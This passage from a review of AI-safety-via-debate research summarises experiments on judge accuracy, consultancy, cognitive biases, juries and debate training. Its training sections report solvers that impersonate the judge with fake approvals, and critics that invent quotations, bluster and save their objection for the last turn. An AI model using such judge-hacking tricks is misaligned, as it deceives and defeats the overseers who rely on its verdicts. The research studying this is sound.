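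|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story itself scored 92.5%, so debate closed more than half of the gap between a judge with no information about the story and one with the full text.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were. Greater persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one, so the judge became more accurate. With consultants, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate. This is some of the best evidence that truth has an advantage in debate. However, the models' developers had trained them to be honest, and they often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer. Part of the honest side's advantage may therefore come from this training, and a model more practised at deception might do better when defending a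 wrong answer.

The debaters in this experiment also had a quotation tool, which compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified only if the words matched exactly. Without such a tool, a judge who wants to know whether a character really said something has to search a story of several thousand words, and these judges didn't have the story. With the tool, they could verify a quotation with almost no effort and use it as evidence of what the story said.

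A genuine quotation can still mislead, for example if the next sentence retracts it. The tool can't detect that, but the opponent can quote the next sentence.

Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered by running debates with arguments only, with quotations only, and with both. The model judge did worst with arguments only and best with quotations only, since any free prose gave the dishonest side more room to persuade. Together with the null results of Parrish and colleagues, this suggests that a good part of the benefit in hidden-text debates comes from two opponents choosing what the judge sees, and less from their reasoning about it.

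Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence. If the debaters couldn't prove what the story said, the dishonest one could invent a different story in which its answer was right. Many real questions have no single text to quote from, and much of the information a language model gets from training has no convenient citation. The judge also has to pay attention to the marks showing which quotations are verified. Some model judges accepted unverified quotations despite instructions not to.

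### When the judge sees the same material

Hiding a text makes the judge less informed than the debaters, but no less able. But people who oversee very capable AI systems may have all the relevant material and still not be able to follow it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of weakness on nine sets of questions. For three sets, they hid an article from the judge. For the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, they hid nothing. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges were models of equal or lower ability.

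Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. When the article was hidden, debate also beat having the judge answer alone, except with the weakest judge. But a judge that could read the article did better than one that heard a debate about it.

On the text questions where nothing was hidden, the comparison with the judge answering alone was mixed:

- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone.
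- GPT-3.5 did better with debate.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as the debaters because it was the same model, did worse with debate.

Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma was too weak to use the arguments and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had nothing to learn from debaters no more capable than itself. If they are right, debate would help only judges of intermediate ability, if any. The two judges in that range gained little or nothing.

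Consultancy was at a disadvantage because the consultant was assigned the wrong answer half the time. To remove that disadvantage, they compared debate and consultancy again, using only the cases in which the consultant, or one of the debaters, defended the answer the model itself would have given. That answer was right on 88% of the hidden-article questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images. On the hidden-article questions, consultancy now led to more correct verdicts than debate.

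A less accurate judge may be more useful for training. Suppose a consultant is right on 88 questions out of 100, and the judge always agrees. The judge also scores 88. Now add an opponent, and suppose the judge catches 6 of the 12 mistakes but lets the opponent persuade it to reject 8 correct answers. The score falls to 86. The first judge is better for someone who just wants answers. But a developer who uses the verdicts as rewards may prefer the second, because the first rewards all 12 mistakes and the second only 6. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues found that with debate, judges did somewhat worse when the chosen answer was right and much better when it was wrong.

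### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must work out an abstract rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. A program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, and a puzzle solution must match the right grid exactly. In their debates, the critic may agree with the proposer.

They measured the judge's verdicts with *macro-F1*, because the proposers were right more often than wrong and plain accuracy is generous to a judge that always agrees. To calculate it, first treat "correct" as the label of interest. Let TP be the number of answers that rightly receive the label, FP the number that wrongly receive it, and FN the number that should have received it but didn't. Then

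F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Do the same for the label "incorrect" and average the two results.

Suppose 70 answers out of 100 are correct. A judge that accepts all 100 is 70% accurate. Its F1 is 140/170 = 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41. A second judge accepts 65 of the 70 correct answers and rejects 15 of the 30 incorrect ones. It is 80% accurate, with F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.60 and a macro-F1 of 0.73. The second judge's accuracy is only 10 points higher, but its macro-F1 is 32 points higher because it rejects some of the incorrect answers.

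The table gives the gain from debate over consultancy for each pairing of debater and judge, in macro-F1 points (0.01 each). The last column, from a separate review of transcripts, shows how often a judge that reached the right verdict had done some checking of its own, such as tracing the program.

| Debater / judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
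| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The first gain falls to 7.3 points when the judge gets simpler instructions, and Elasky and colleagues consider this lower figure the safer estimate. The last two results are indistinguishable from zero, but the samples were too small to rule out a gain of three to five points.

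Debate improved on consultancy mostly because the judge rejected more wrong answers. With Gemini, the judge endorsed a wrong answer in 18.3% of all consultancies and 8.3% of all debates. In the other two successful pairings, the rate was 9.2 and 7.3 percentage points lower in debate. The judge rarely rejected correct answers in either format. When the researchers added a second consultant with its own answer to the two Qwen pairings, the judge did no better with the larger models and worse with the smaller ones.

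### The two conditions for a gain

Elasky and colleagues use two conditions to explain why only some pairings succeeded. First, the critic must tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does when the judge sees only the answer. This difference, the *critic-judge gap*, was clearly positive for the three successful pairings, slightly negative for gpt-oss, and 0.7 points for the smaller Qwen models.

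Debate can fail to help a judge even when checking an answer is easier than producing one. All five debater models were better at checking than at solving, but the judges for two of them gained nothing. A critic has nothing to add if the judge finds checking just as easy.

The second condition is that the judge must check the critic's claims. One programming task was to build a tree (a branching structure of linked points) in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a requested total. The proposer's program rejected a total only if it was smaller than the number of points. The critic objected that the smallest possible total for n points is 2n − 1. For three points that is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the program would wrongly accept 3 or 4. The judge had approved the program without the critic, after rerunning the examples in the problem. With the critic, the judge worked out the minimum for itself,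 tried a case that neither debater had run, and rejected the program.

The gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection differently. The critic correctly pointed out that a program failed on the input 0, where the right output was 1, although it said the program would print 0 when it would actually print 4. The judge drew up a table of checks in which the program had a special rule for 0 and correctly printed 1. The program had no such rule, but the judge declared it correct with 99% confidence.

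In both cases, the judge could easily check the objection by tracing a few lines of code on a small input, but this only helps if the judge actually does the check.

The evidence for the second condition is weaker than for the first. Both conditions held on the same three pairings and failed on the same two, so these experiments can't separate them. On the successful pairings, the judge's score in debate also ended up within three points of the critic's own score, as would happen if the judge copied the critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a post rewritten in June, reports the larger Qwen judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it labelled correctly. Recall fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when it was wrong. Cases that fool the critic are probably harder, which would explain some of the drop. But the researchers suspect that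 much of the judging is rubber-stamping, despite the visible checking in the transcripts.

They describe the two conditions as a hypothesis that fits five pairings, not as an established law. The judge and critic always came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots.

Two further tests on the programming problems support the idea that the gap between critic and judge matters. The researchers kept the debates between the larger Qwen models and changed the judge, the judge's instructions, or both. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example.

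| Judge | Macro-F1 with consultancy | Macro-F1 with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original instructions | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler instructions | 0.774 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original instructions | 0.805 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler instructions | 0.820 | 0.839 |

Debate scores hardly change as the judge gets better at assessing an answer without a critic, but consultancy scores rise, and in the last row the difference between the two is no longer statistically significant. The critic seems to determine how high debate scores are, and the judge's own ability determines how much they improve on consultancy.

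### Further rebuttals added nothing

The later turns mattered surprisingly little in these experiments, even though the protocols with proofs depend on a long exchange that narrows the disagreement. When Elasky and colleagues showed the judge only the proposer's answer and the critic's opening statement, the score on the successful pairings was statistically the same as with the full debate, and the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant effect from cutting debates from three rounds to one, and in the hidden-story debates of Khan and colleagues, a weak model judge became less accurate after the second round.

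These results don't show that rebuttal is useless, because the critic's opening is already a reply to the proposer's answer. That one informed reply accounted for the gain, and further replies added nothing measurable. The tasks may partly explain this, since naming one failing input is enough to show that a program is incorrect, whereas an argument about a drug trial may need several exchanges to reach a point that a judge can check. Later turns could also matter more in training, which these experiments didn't involve.

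### Mathematics, and an objection to the measure

The June post adds competition mathematics, with more than 700 problems for each pairing.

| Debater / judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

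Elasky and colleagues count the first two rows as successes because debate beats consultancy. By that measure, debate succeeds in five of the eight combinations of subject and model pairing. The gpt-oss result looks much less impressive next to the first column, because that judge did just as well when it saw the answer without any argument. Consultancy lowered all three judges' scores because a one-sided defence made them too willing to agree. For the gpt-oss judge, debate did no more than reverse that drop. The larger Qwen judge scored about five to seven points higher with debate than when it saw the answer alone.

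The choice of baseline matters less for the three original successes. On those, full debate beats the answer alone by 15 to 19 points.

A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 can favour a judge for giving balanced verdicts rather than accurate ones. Suppose half the answers are correct and two judges guess at random. A judge that says "correct" half the time has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one that says it 90% of the time has about 0.40, though both are right half the time on average. Consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree, so debate could score higher for this reason alone. In reply, the researchers published plain accuracy figures. Debate still led by about 11 points on both puzzle pairings and by 7.6 points on code with the larger Qwen models. In mathematics, the accuracy gains were smaller than the gains in macro-F1, at 2.5 points for those models and 5.0 for gpt-oss.

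The same commenter said that a critic that doesn't have to disagree is closer to an assistant for the grader than to an opponent, and the researchers agreed that their debates were not adversarial. The results therefore show that a second opinion from a better-informed model helps a judge that can use it, but they are limited evidence about competition. In the hidden-story experiments, one side always had to argue for a wrong answer, but the judge could rely on certified quotations.

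### As the gap widens

The critic-judge gap can make debate look better as the judge gets weaker, because a weak judge has more to gain, but a larger gain doesn't mean the final verdict is reliable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a judge picks the right side when the debaters are much more capable than it is. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, a chess system in which a player rated 400 points above another should win about 10 games out of 11.

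They estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time at a gap of 400 points, and less often at larger gaps. This was by far the highest rate among the four forms of oversight they studied, but the comparison favors debate because a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time, while random play almost never succeeds in the other three. Debate's estimated rate is therefore less than two percentage points better than chance. It is also a projection from fitted lines, and it assumes the best possible chain of steps, in which each overseer checks a somewhat stronger model that then becomes the next overseer.

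Engels and colleagues ran their main set of debates on questions about common misconceptions. Judges with greater general ability did better, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. The researchers expected this of the debaters, since the same improvement helps both sides of a debate. They found a similar pattern on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, the more capable judges were hardly better either.

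## Debates before judges who start with the wrong belief

The judges in the hidden-story experiments hadn't read the story, so they started with little reason to prefer either answer. But many real judges already have an opinion. Someone who believes that a vaccine is dangerous will doubt the debater who says it is safe, while the other debater only has to confirm what the judge already thinks. Two studies recorded what judges believed before the debate and tested whether debate corrected them.

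### COVID-19 and the climate

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views and asked them to judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Each judge talked either with two AI advisors arguing opposite sides or with a single AI advisor. Judges who heard both sides argued were 4 to 10 points more accurate than those with a single advisor, depending on the subject, and their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right.

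Sceptical judges, who tended to misjudge the claims at first, improved by 4.7 points. Judges with mainstream views improved by up to 15.2 points on the COVID-19 claims. So debate helped people who started out wrong, but it helped most when judges' general outlook already favoured the truth. Two groups can therefore both become more accurate and still end up further apart.

### Technologies that few people follow

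Most participants had heard a lot about COVID-19 beforehand. Carro and colleagues chose ten less familiar scientific and technical developments, including quantum computers, supersonic passenger aircraft and mirror molecules (mirror images of the molecules found in living things), and wrote ten questions about each.

Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that humans have or haven't built aircraft that can reliably fly at the speed of sound. About half chose the false one. Participants then answered a narrower question, in this example whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two answers over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn, and participants answered the narrower question again.

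In this debate, one side pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976 and that the ban kept it off routes across America. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. The rules required debaters to stay consistent with their answers, so that the one with the false answer wouldn't drift towards agreeing with its opponent.

The study included 507 people across five versions of the experiment. The table covers the two versions that directly compare debate with consultancy.

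| Format | General belief at the start | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | True | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | False | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy | All | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate | All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |

The overall gain from debate was statistically significant (p = .028), though the gains within each group were not. The final score of 57.6% is not impressive in itself, since tossing a coin for each of the 92 judges would do at least as well about 9% of the time. A group that starts at 41% would also rise towards 50% just by guessing again.

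But guessing does not easily explain the pattern of switching. Before the debate, 54 judges were wrong and 38 were right. Afterwards, 19 of the 54 (35%) had switched to the right answer and 4 of the 38 (11%) had switched to the wrong one, so the mistaken judges changed their minds about three times as often. Even so, most people who started with the false general belief gave the wrong answer at the end.

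The lack of improvement in accuracy with consultancy is less informative, because the consultant again had to defend the false statement in some sessions. Overall, 16 judges switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. More worryingly, the judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a bigger rise than with debate (58 to 68), although they had become no more accurate.

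Judges' confidence after a debate was somewhat informative about their accuracy. When Carro and colleagues pooled the debate judges with those from a group version of the experiment, 61.3% were right. Among judges who reported confidence of 85 or more, 75.0% were right, but they made up only about a quarter of the pool. A developer using the verdicts as rewards could keep only the confident ones, but would need to collect about four judgments for each one kept.

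Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. After the debate about the 1970s ban, for instance, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. They got 58.4% right, almost the same as judges who answered the debated question. Carro and colleagues suggest that the correction carries over to related questions, but their margin of error runs from 49% to 67%, so it may not carry over at all.

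### AI judges, with and without an assigned belief

Carro and colleagues ran the same debates before AI judges. In one version, the judges answered as they normally would. In another, their instructions gave half of them the true general belief and the other half the false one.

| Judge | Normal: before → after | Assigned belief: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
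| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |

Among the normal judges in the table, only GPT-5.2's change is statistically significant (p = .044). Its gain is equal to removing more than a third of its mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4's fall narrowly misses significance (p = .068), and its accuracy fell by a similar amount with a consultant, from 84.4% to 76.6%. The worst result came from Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, whose accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

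The larger models had probably learned most of the answers in training, so debate had little to correct. Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when it has to overturn a belief. This fits the earlier finding by Elasky and colleagues that a critic adds little when the judge can already assess the answer equally well.

It isn't clear that assigning models a false belief produced judges who were really mistaken. Gemini 2.5 Pro normally got 91.8% of the questions right, but with the false belief it got only 3.5% right before the debate. This drop came from role-playing rather than a loss of knowledge. The instructions were to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. After the debate, its accuracy rose to 20.2%, whereas accuracy with the false belief fell from 16.7%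 to 5.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. These differences may reflect how each model balanced the two instructions, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge, more than how well debate corrects a mistake.

Rahman and colleagues had reached a more hopeful conclusion about AI judges. In their study, AI judges given human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for AI judges without personas. The researchers suggest that AI judges with personas could help supervise the most advanced models.

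The two studies disagree about what happens when an AI judge is given a point of view. Personas were associated with higher accuracy in the first study, while assigned beliefs lowered accuracy to between 50% and 61% in the second. Carro and colleagues suspect that the methods differed in how far the induced belief overrode the model's existing knowledge. The studies also differ on ordinary AI judges, which only matched people on COVID-19 and the climate but, except for small models, beat them by at least 20 points on the less familiar technologies. The 78.5% figure compares kinds of judge, so it doesn't show how much debate improved any of them.

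The evidence about human judges is more consistent. Debate beat a single advisor in both studies, on familiar and unfamiliar subjects. Human judges gained more in the second study, where they had more room to improve and each saw only one debate.

### Mistakes that a debater can aim for

A debater who can predict a judge's mistakes can exploit them, whether they come from a false belief about supersonic aircraft or a weakness for certain styles of argument. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested four such styles in debates over who was guilty in a detective story. They rewrote one side's speeches to rely on information the judge had seen early on, to contain faulty logic, to use professional-sounding jargon, or to be longer. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

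The rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 points towards the side that used it, whether that side accused the real culprit or an innocent suspect. The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was significant on its own.

This is good evidence that style can sway a judge, but weaker evidence of how well an opponent can counter it. The researchers left the other side's speeches unchanged from the original debate, so the opponent never replied to the rewritten argument or pointed out its faulty logic. Only 30% of participants correctly identified, unaided, which side was using a trick. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so a live opponent who exposed the trick might have reduced its effect. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and had pushed none the other way.

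Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each of the four stories always used the same speaking order, so the two in which the truthful side spoke first may just have been easier.

A judge's average error rate can understate the danger, because a trained debater has some control over which questions the judge decides. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* warns that debaters may steer towards questions quite unlike the ones people normally answer. If a dishonest debater can usually steer the argument to a question the judge gets wrong, a judge who errs on only one ordinary question in a hundred could be wrong in most debates.

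*Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) proposes using juries of varied judges to guard against such errors. The paper is about debates that repeatedly split a claim into smaller ones. Carro and colleagues tested the jury proposal.

Variety among judges can make a jury more accurate. Suppose three judges are each wrong about one question in a hundred and decide by majority. The jury is no better than one judge if they are all wrong about the same questions, but if their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about only 3 questions in 10,000. A dishonest debater then has far fewer questions to exploit, though it may need only one.

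Adding jurors can make the majority less likely to be right when most of them share a mistake. If each juror independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71%. But if each has only a 40% chance, the figures fall to 35% and 29%.

### Juries of people and juries of models

Carro and colleagues formed human juries retrospectively by sorting judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counting their votes. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. With each vote weighted by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant.

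Voting accounts for only part of the improvement. In the experiments that supplied these judges, individual accuracy rose from about 48% to about 59%. Because individual accuracy started below half and finished above it, voting lowered the starting score and raised the final one. A fairer measure of what the weighted vote added is its lead of roughly seven points over a single judge who has read the debate.

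Discussing the question didn't help people further. In one version, groups of two to four discussed it in a chat room for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, and accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another, each person discussed it with two AI models that took opposite sides, and the small improvement was not significant.

No way of combining AI judges' verdicts significantly improved a panel's accuracy overall, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Forcing a panel of identical models to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Each panel included judges assigned a true belief and judges assigned a false one, and the researchers tracked what happened to those in the minority after the debate.

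| Panel | Minority judges who gave up the right answer | Minority judges who gave up the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, varied models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, varied models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, the minority gave way more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The varied panels showed the opposite pattern, though the difference between varied and uniform panels was statistically significant only with seven judges. In the seven-judge varied panels, discussion raised accuracy significantly, from 58.3% to 64.3%, but these panels had scored 61.3% before they read the debate.

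This is encouraging for varied juries, but it doesn't show that variety was the cause. The varied panels included other models, some more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4, and gave the judges different personas. The wrong judges may again have been stubborn because of their instructions. Carro and colleagues also didn't test a simple vote among varied models.

Results for smaller models are discouraging. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested models as judges of answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions, and gave them the correct answers to check against. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and majority voting among three judges added 0.06 percentage points. Discussion between judges lowered accuracy in every arrangement tested, including one that mixed different models. Judges who have the correct answer need less help from each other,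 so the study tells us little about harder questions, but it shows that different models can talk each other out of correct verdicts.

None of these juries faced a debater that was looking for mistakes the jurors shared. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for statements the researchers had written in advance, and it could not learn from earlier verdicts which mistakes those were.

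## Training AI systems to win debates

Unlike the debaters in those experiments, a debater in training learns from the verdicts, so the judge's mistakes do much more harm. A mistaken verdict not only produces one wrong answer but also encourages the debater to give more answers of the same kind.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, except that it accepts 80% of wrong solutions that include a false claim that an examiner has already confirmed them. Hardly any solutions include this claim at first, so a test before training would put the judge's accuracy at about 90%. But on a problem that is too hard for the model, an honest attempt gets an average reward of 0.1, while an attempt with the false claim gets 0.8. Training will therefore make the claim common, and the same judge will then accept most wrong solutions.

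Tricks like this may also be easier to learn than the task itself. When Kenton and colleagues cut the number of training problems to a fifth, a model trained on the true answers earned noticeably less reward on new problems, while a model trained to convince an AI judge lost only a little. They suggest that a judge may have the same weaknesses on every question, whereas mathematical skills apply only to certain kinds of problem.

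### Debaters trained on hidden stories

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) again used questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates against copies of itself, with a version of GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Training the debaters made the judge about 4 percentage points more accurate, although they were rewarded only for winning. Training consultants to persuade the same judge without an opponent produced no such gain.

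After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story. The consultants quoted less, though this trend was barely significant, and repeated themselves more. Debaters that did well with the training judge also did well with a different model, GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the training judge's quirks.

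Replies between the debaters contributed little. Arnesen and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the arguments:

| What the judge saw | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants side by side, neither seeing the other's case | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the advantage came from hearing a case for each answer. Verdicts were just as accurate when debates had only one round and nobody could reply.

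Each debater had to argue for an assigned answer, so training could improve the arguments but not the answers. A developer who wants a model to be right more often has to let it choose its own answer and see whether the judge's rewards lead it to choose correct ones.

### A solver, a critic and a fixed judge

Kenton and colleagues ran this test at Google DeepMind in 2026. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned both to solve competition mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. In both roles it could reason privately before writing what the others saw. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed throughout. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out test problems, slightly more than the solver did at the start, but the solver soon overtook it.

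In the runs without a critic, about 90% of the solver's solutions contained comments impersonating the judge by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one of the problems, a secretary always types the top letter on a pile. The boss adds nine letters to the pile in order during the day, and the secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, followed by whichever of the first seven letters remain, which gives 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may bring it at any point in the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 1 places in the order for letter 9, plus the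 case where it has already been typed. Adding up *k* + 2 over all 128 possible sets of remaining letters gives the right answer, 704.

The solver then added approving remarks from an imaginary critic and judge, including "Very easy to follow. Correct. Easy win." The real judge repeated the faulty argument and accepted 128.

Adding a critic, under the zero-sum rule described earlier (rewards of *r* and 1 − *r*), changed what happened over the course of training. The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training directly on the true answers, which would be impossible on the tasks that debate is meant for, reached 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered

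(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45,

or about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's unaided verdicts and training on the truth.

The gain is small and comes from only a few training runs, three without a critic, four with a critic, and one with the true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

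Without a critic, accuracy declined after its peak while reward kept rising, so a developer without the true answers could not tell when to stop training. Training with a critic kept accuracy close to its peak, and the judge's verdicts continued to track the truth for much longer. It was also slower, partly because half of the training went into the critic.

### What the critic learned

In most runs, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions and object only to errors that affected the answer. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, because the reward for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong outweighed the instruction.

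Some of the critic's objections were good. One problem asked for the smallest possible product of two sums of ratios, given that the sums add up to 8. The solver found a lower bound for the first sum, assumed that the sum could reach it, and got about 15.86. The critic objected that, at this bound, the equation whose solutions should be three positive ratios has only one real solution. The judge could check this, and ruled against the solver. The right answer is about 15.97, close enough that a judge comparing the solver's answer with a rough estimate would probably have missed the error.

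On another problem, the solver was right, but the critic accused it of contradicting itself. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the accusation. The false objection was harmless only because the judge was able and willing to check it.

Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, since developers would keep only the solver's first answer after training. They compare the ideal critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The critic's arguments should usually be more effective when the solver's answer has a real flaw. In practice the critic fell short of this ideal, calling for rejection in bold type and capital letters, often without much substance.

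Telling the solver to give wrong answers on purpose made its accuracy much lower at first, but training raised it to about the usual peak, with or without a critic. Kenton and colleagues think ignoring the instruction and solving the problem was an easier way to win. They call this a mild test, and a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to correct.

Preliminary runs that allowed a draw, or that used a fixed critic, did no better than training without a critic. In this setting, the critic seems to have helped only when its incentives opposed the solver's and it kept learning alongside the solver, though the evidence for both conditions is thin.

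### Limits on the critic's length

All of these results depended on limiting how much the critic could write. Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and reduced the critic's reward when it exceeded them. Without a limit, the critic wrote much longer critiques and won on almost all problems, because the judge tended to favor the longer text. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. Even at 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

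The critic has an advantage because it reads the solution before choosing its attack, while the solver has to write one solution that will survive any attack. Some advantage may be useful, as it forces the solver to be very convincing. But when the critic wins regardless of the solution, the solver learns nothing about which solutions are better.

A word limit restricts honest criticism as well as bluster, because a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error to a weaker judge. The researchers think debate training with current models leads to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrain the players, and they would like to find a less crude restraint than a word limit.

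A separate experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that the judge is part of the problem. They kept the solver fixed and trained critics using the true answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for getting the judge to classify them correctly improved only slowly. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn which true arguments work.

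### A rebuttal for a weaker judge

To test a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues removed their judge's private reasoning and limited its written verdict to under fifty words. The judge could then rarely solve a problem itself. Without a critic, the solver hacked the judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the solver's accuracy, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With this rebuttal, the solver's accuracy came close to the level reached with the ordinary judge and a critic but no rebuttal.

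This seems to have happened because the weaker judge accepted the critic's false claims. The critic invented quotations from the solution and wrongly accused the solver of misreading the problem. A rebuttal lets the solver deny these claims before the judge decides. The trained solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations, but the judge still focused more on the mathematics when it received the rebuttal.

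In preliminary runs with the ordinary judge, the extra turn showed no benefit. Further replies also made no measurable difference in the earlier results with untrained debaters. Rebuttal may help more when the critic has learned to bluff and the judge can't catch the bluff alone.

### A critic that attacked everything

Another team trained debaters at about the same time and got a more worrying result. Their model, Qwen3-30B, both solved problems from MATH, a collection of competition maths questions, and criticised the solutions. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the judge. In one version, the critic spoke once, after the solution. In a longer version, the solver then replied and the critic spoke again.

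The solver's accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, its accuracy after debate training was between the results of training without a critic and training on the true answers, as in the Google DeepMind experiment. But the judge's verdicts got worse, and in the longer version they worsened sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

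The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it contained an error. In the longer version, it also learned to agree with the solver in its first turn and then declare the solution incorrect in its last, when the solver could no longer reply. A stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, was also increasingly swayed by the critic, but more slowly.

The team blamed two rules. The critic earned its reward only when the judge rejected the solution, so it had no reason to be honest about a correct one, and it also spoke last. They suggested penalising the critic when the solver can show that its attack is baseless, or having both sides submit their final statements at the same time, but they didn't yet know whether these changes would work or just lead to new tricks.

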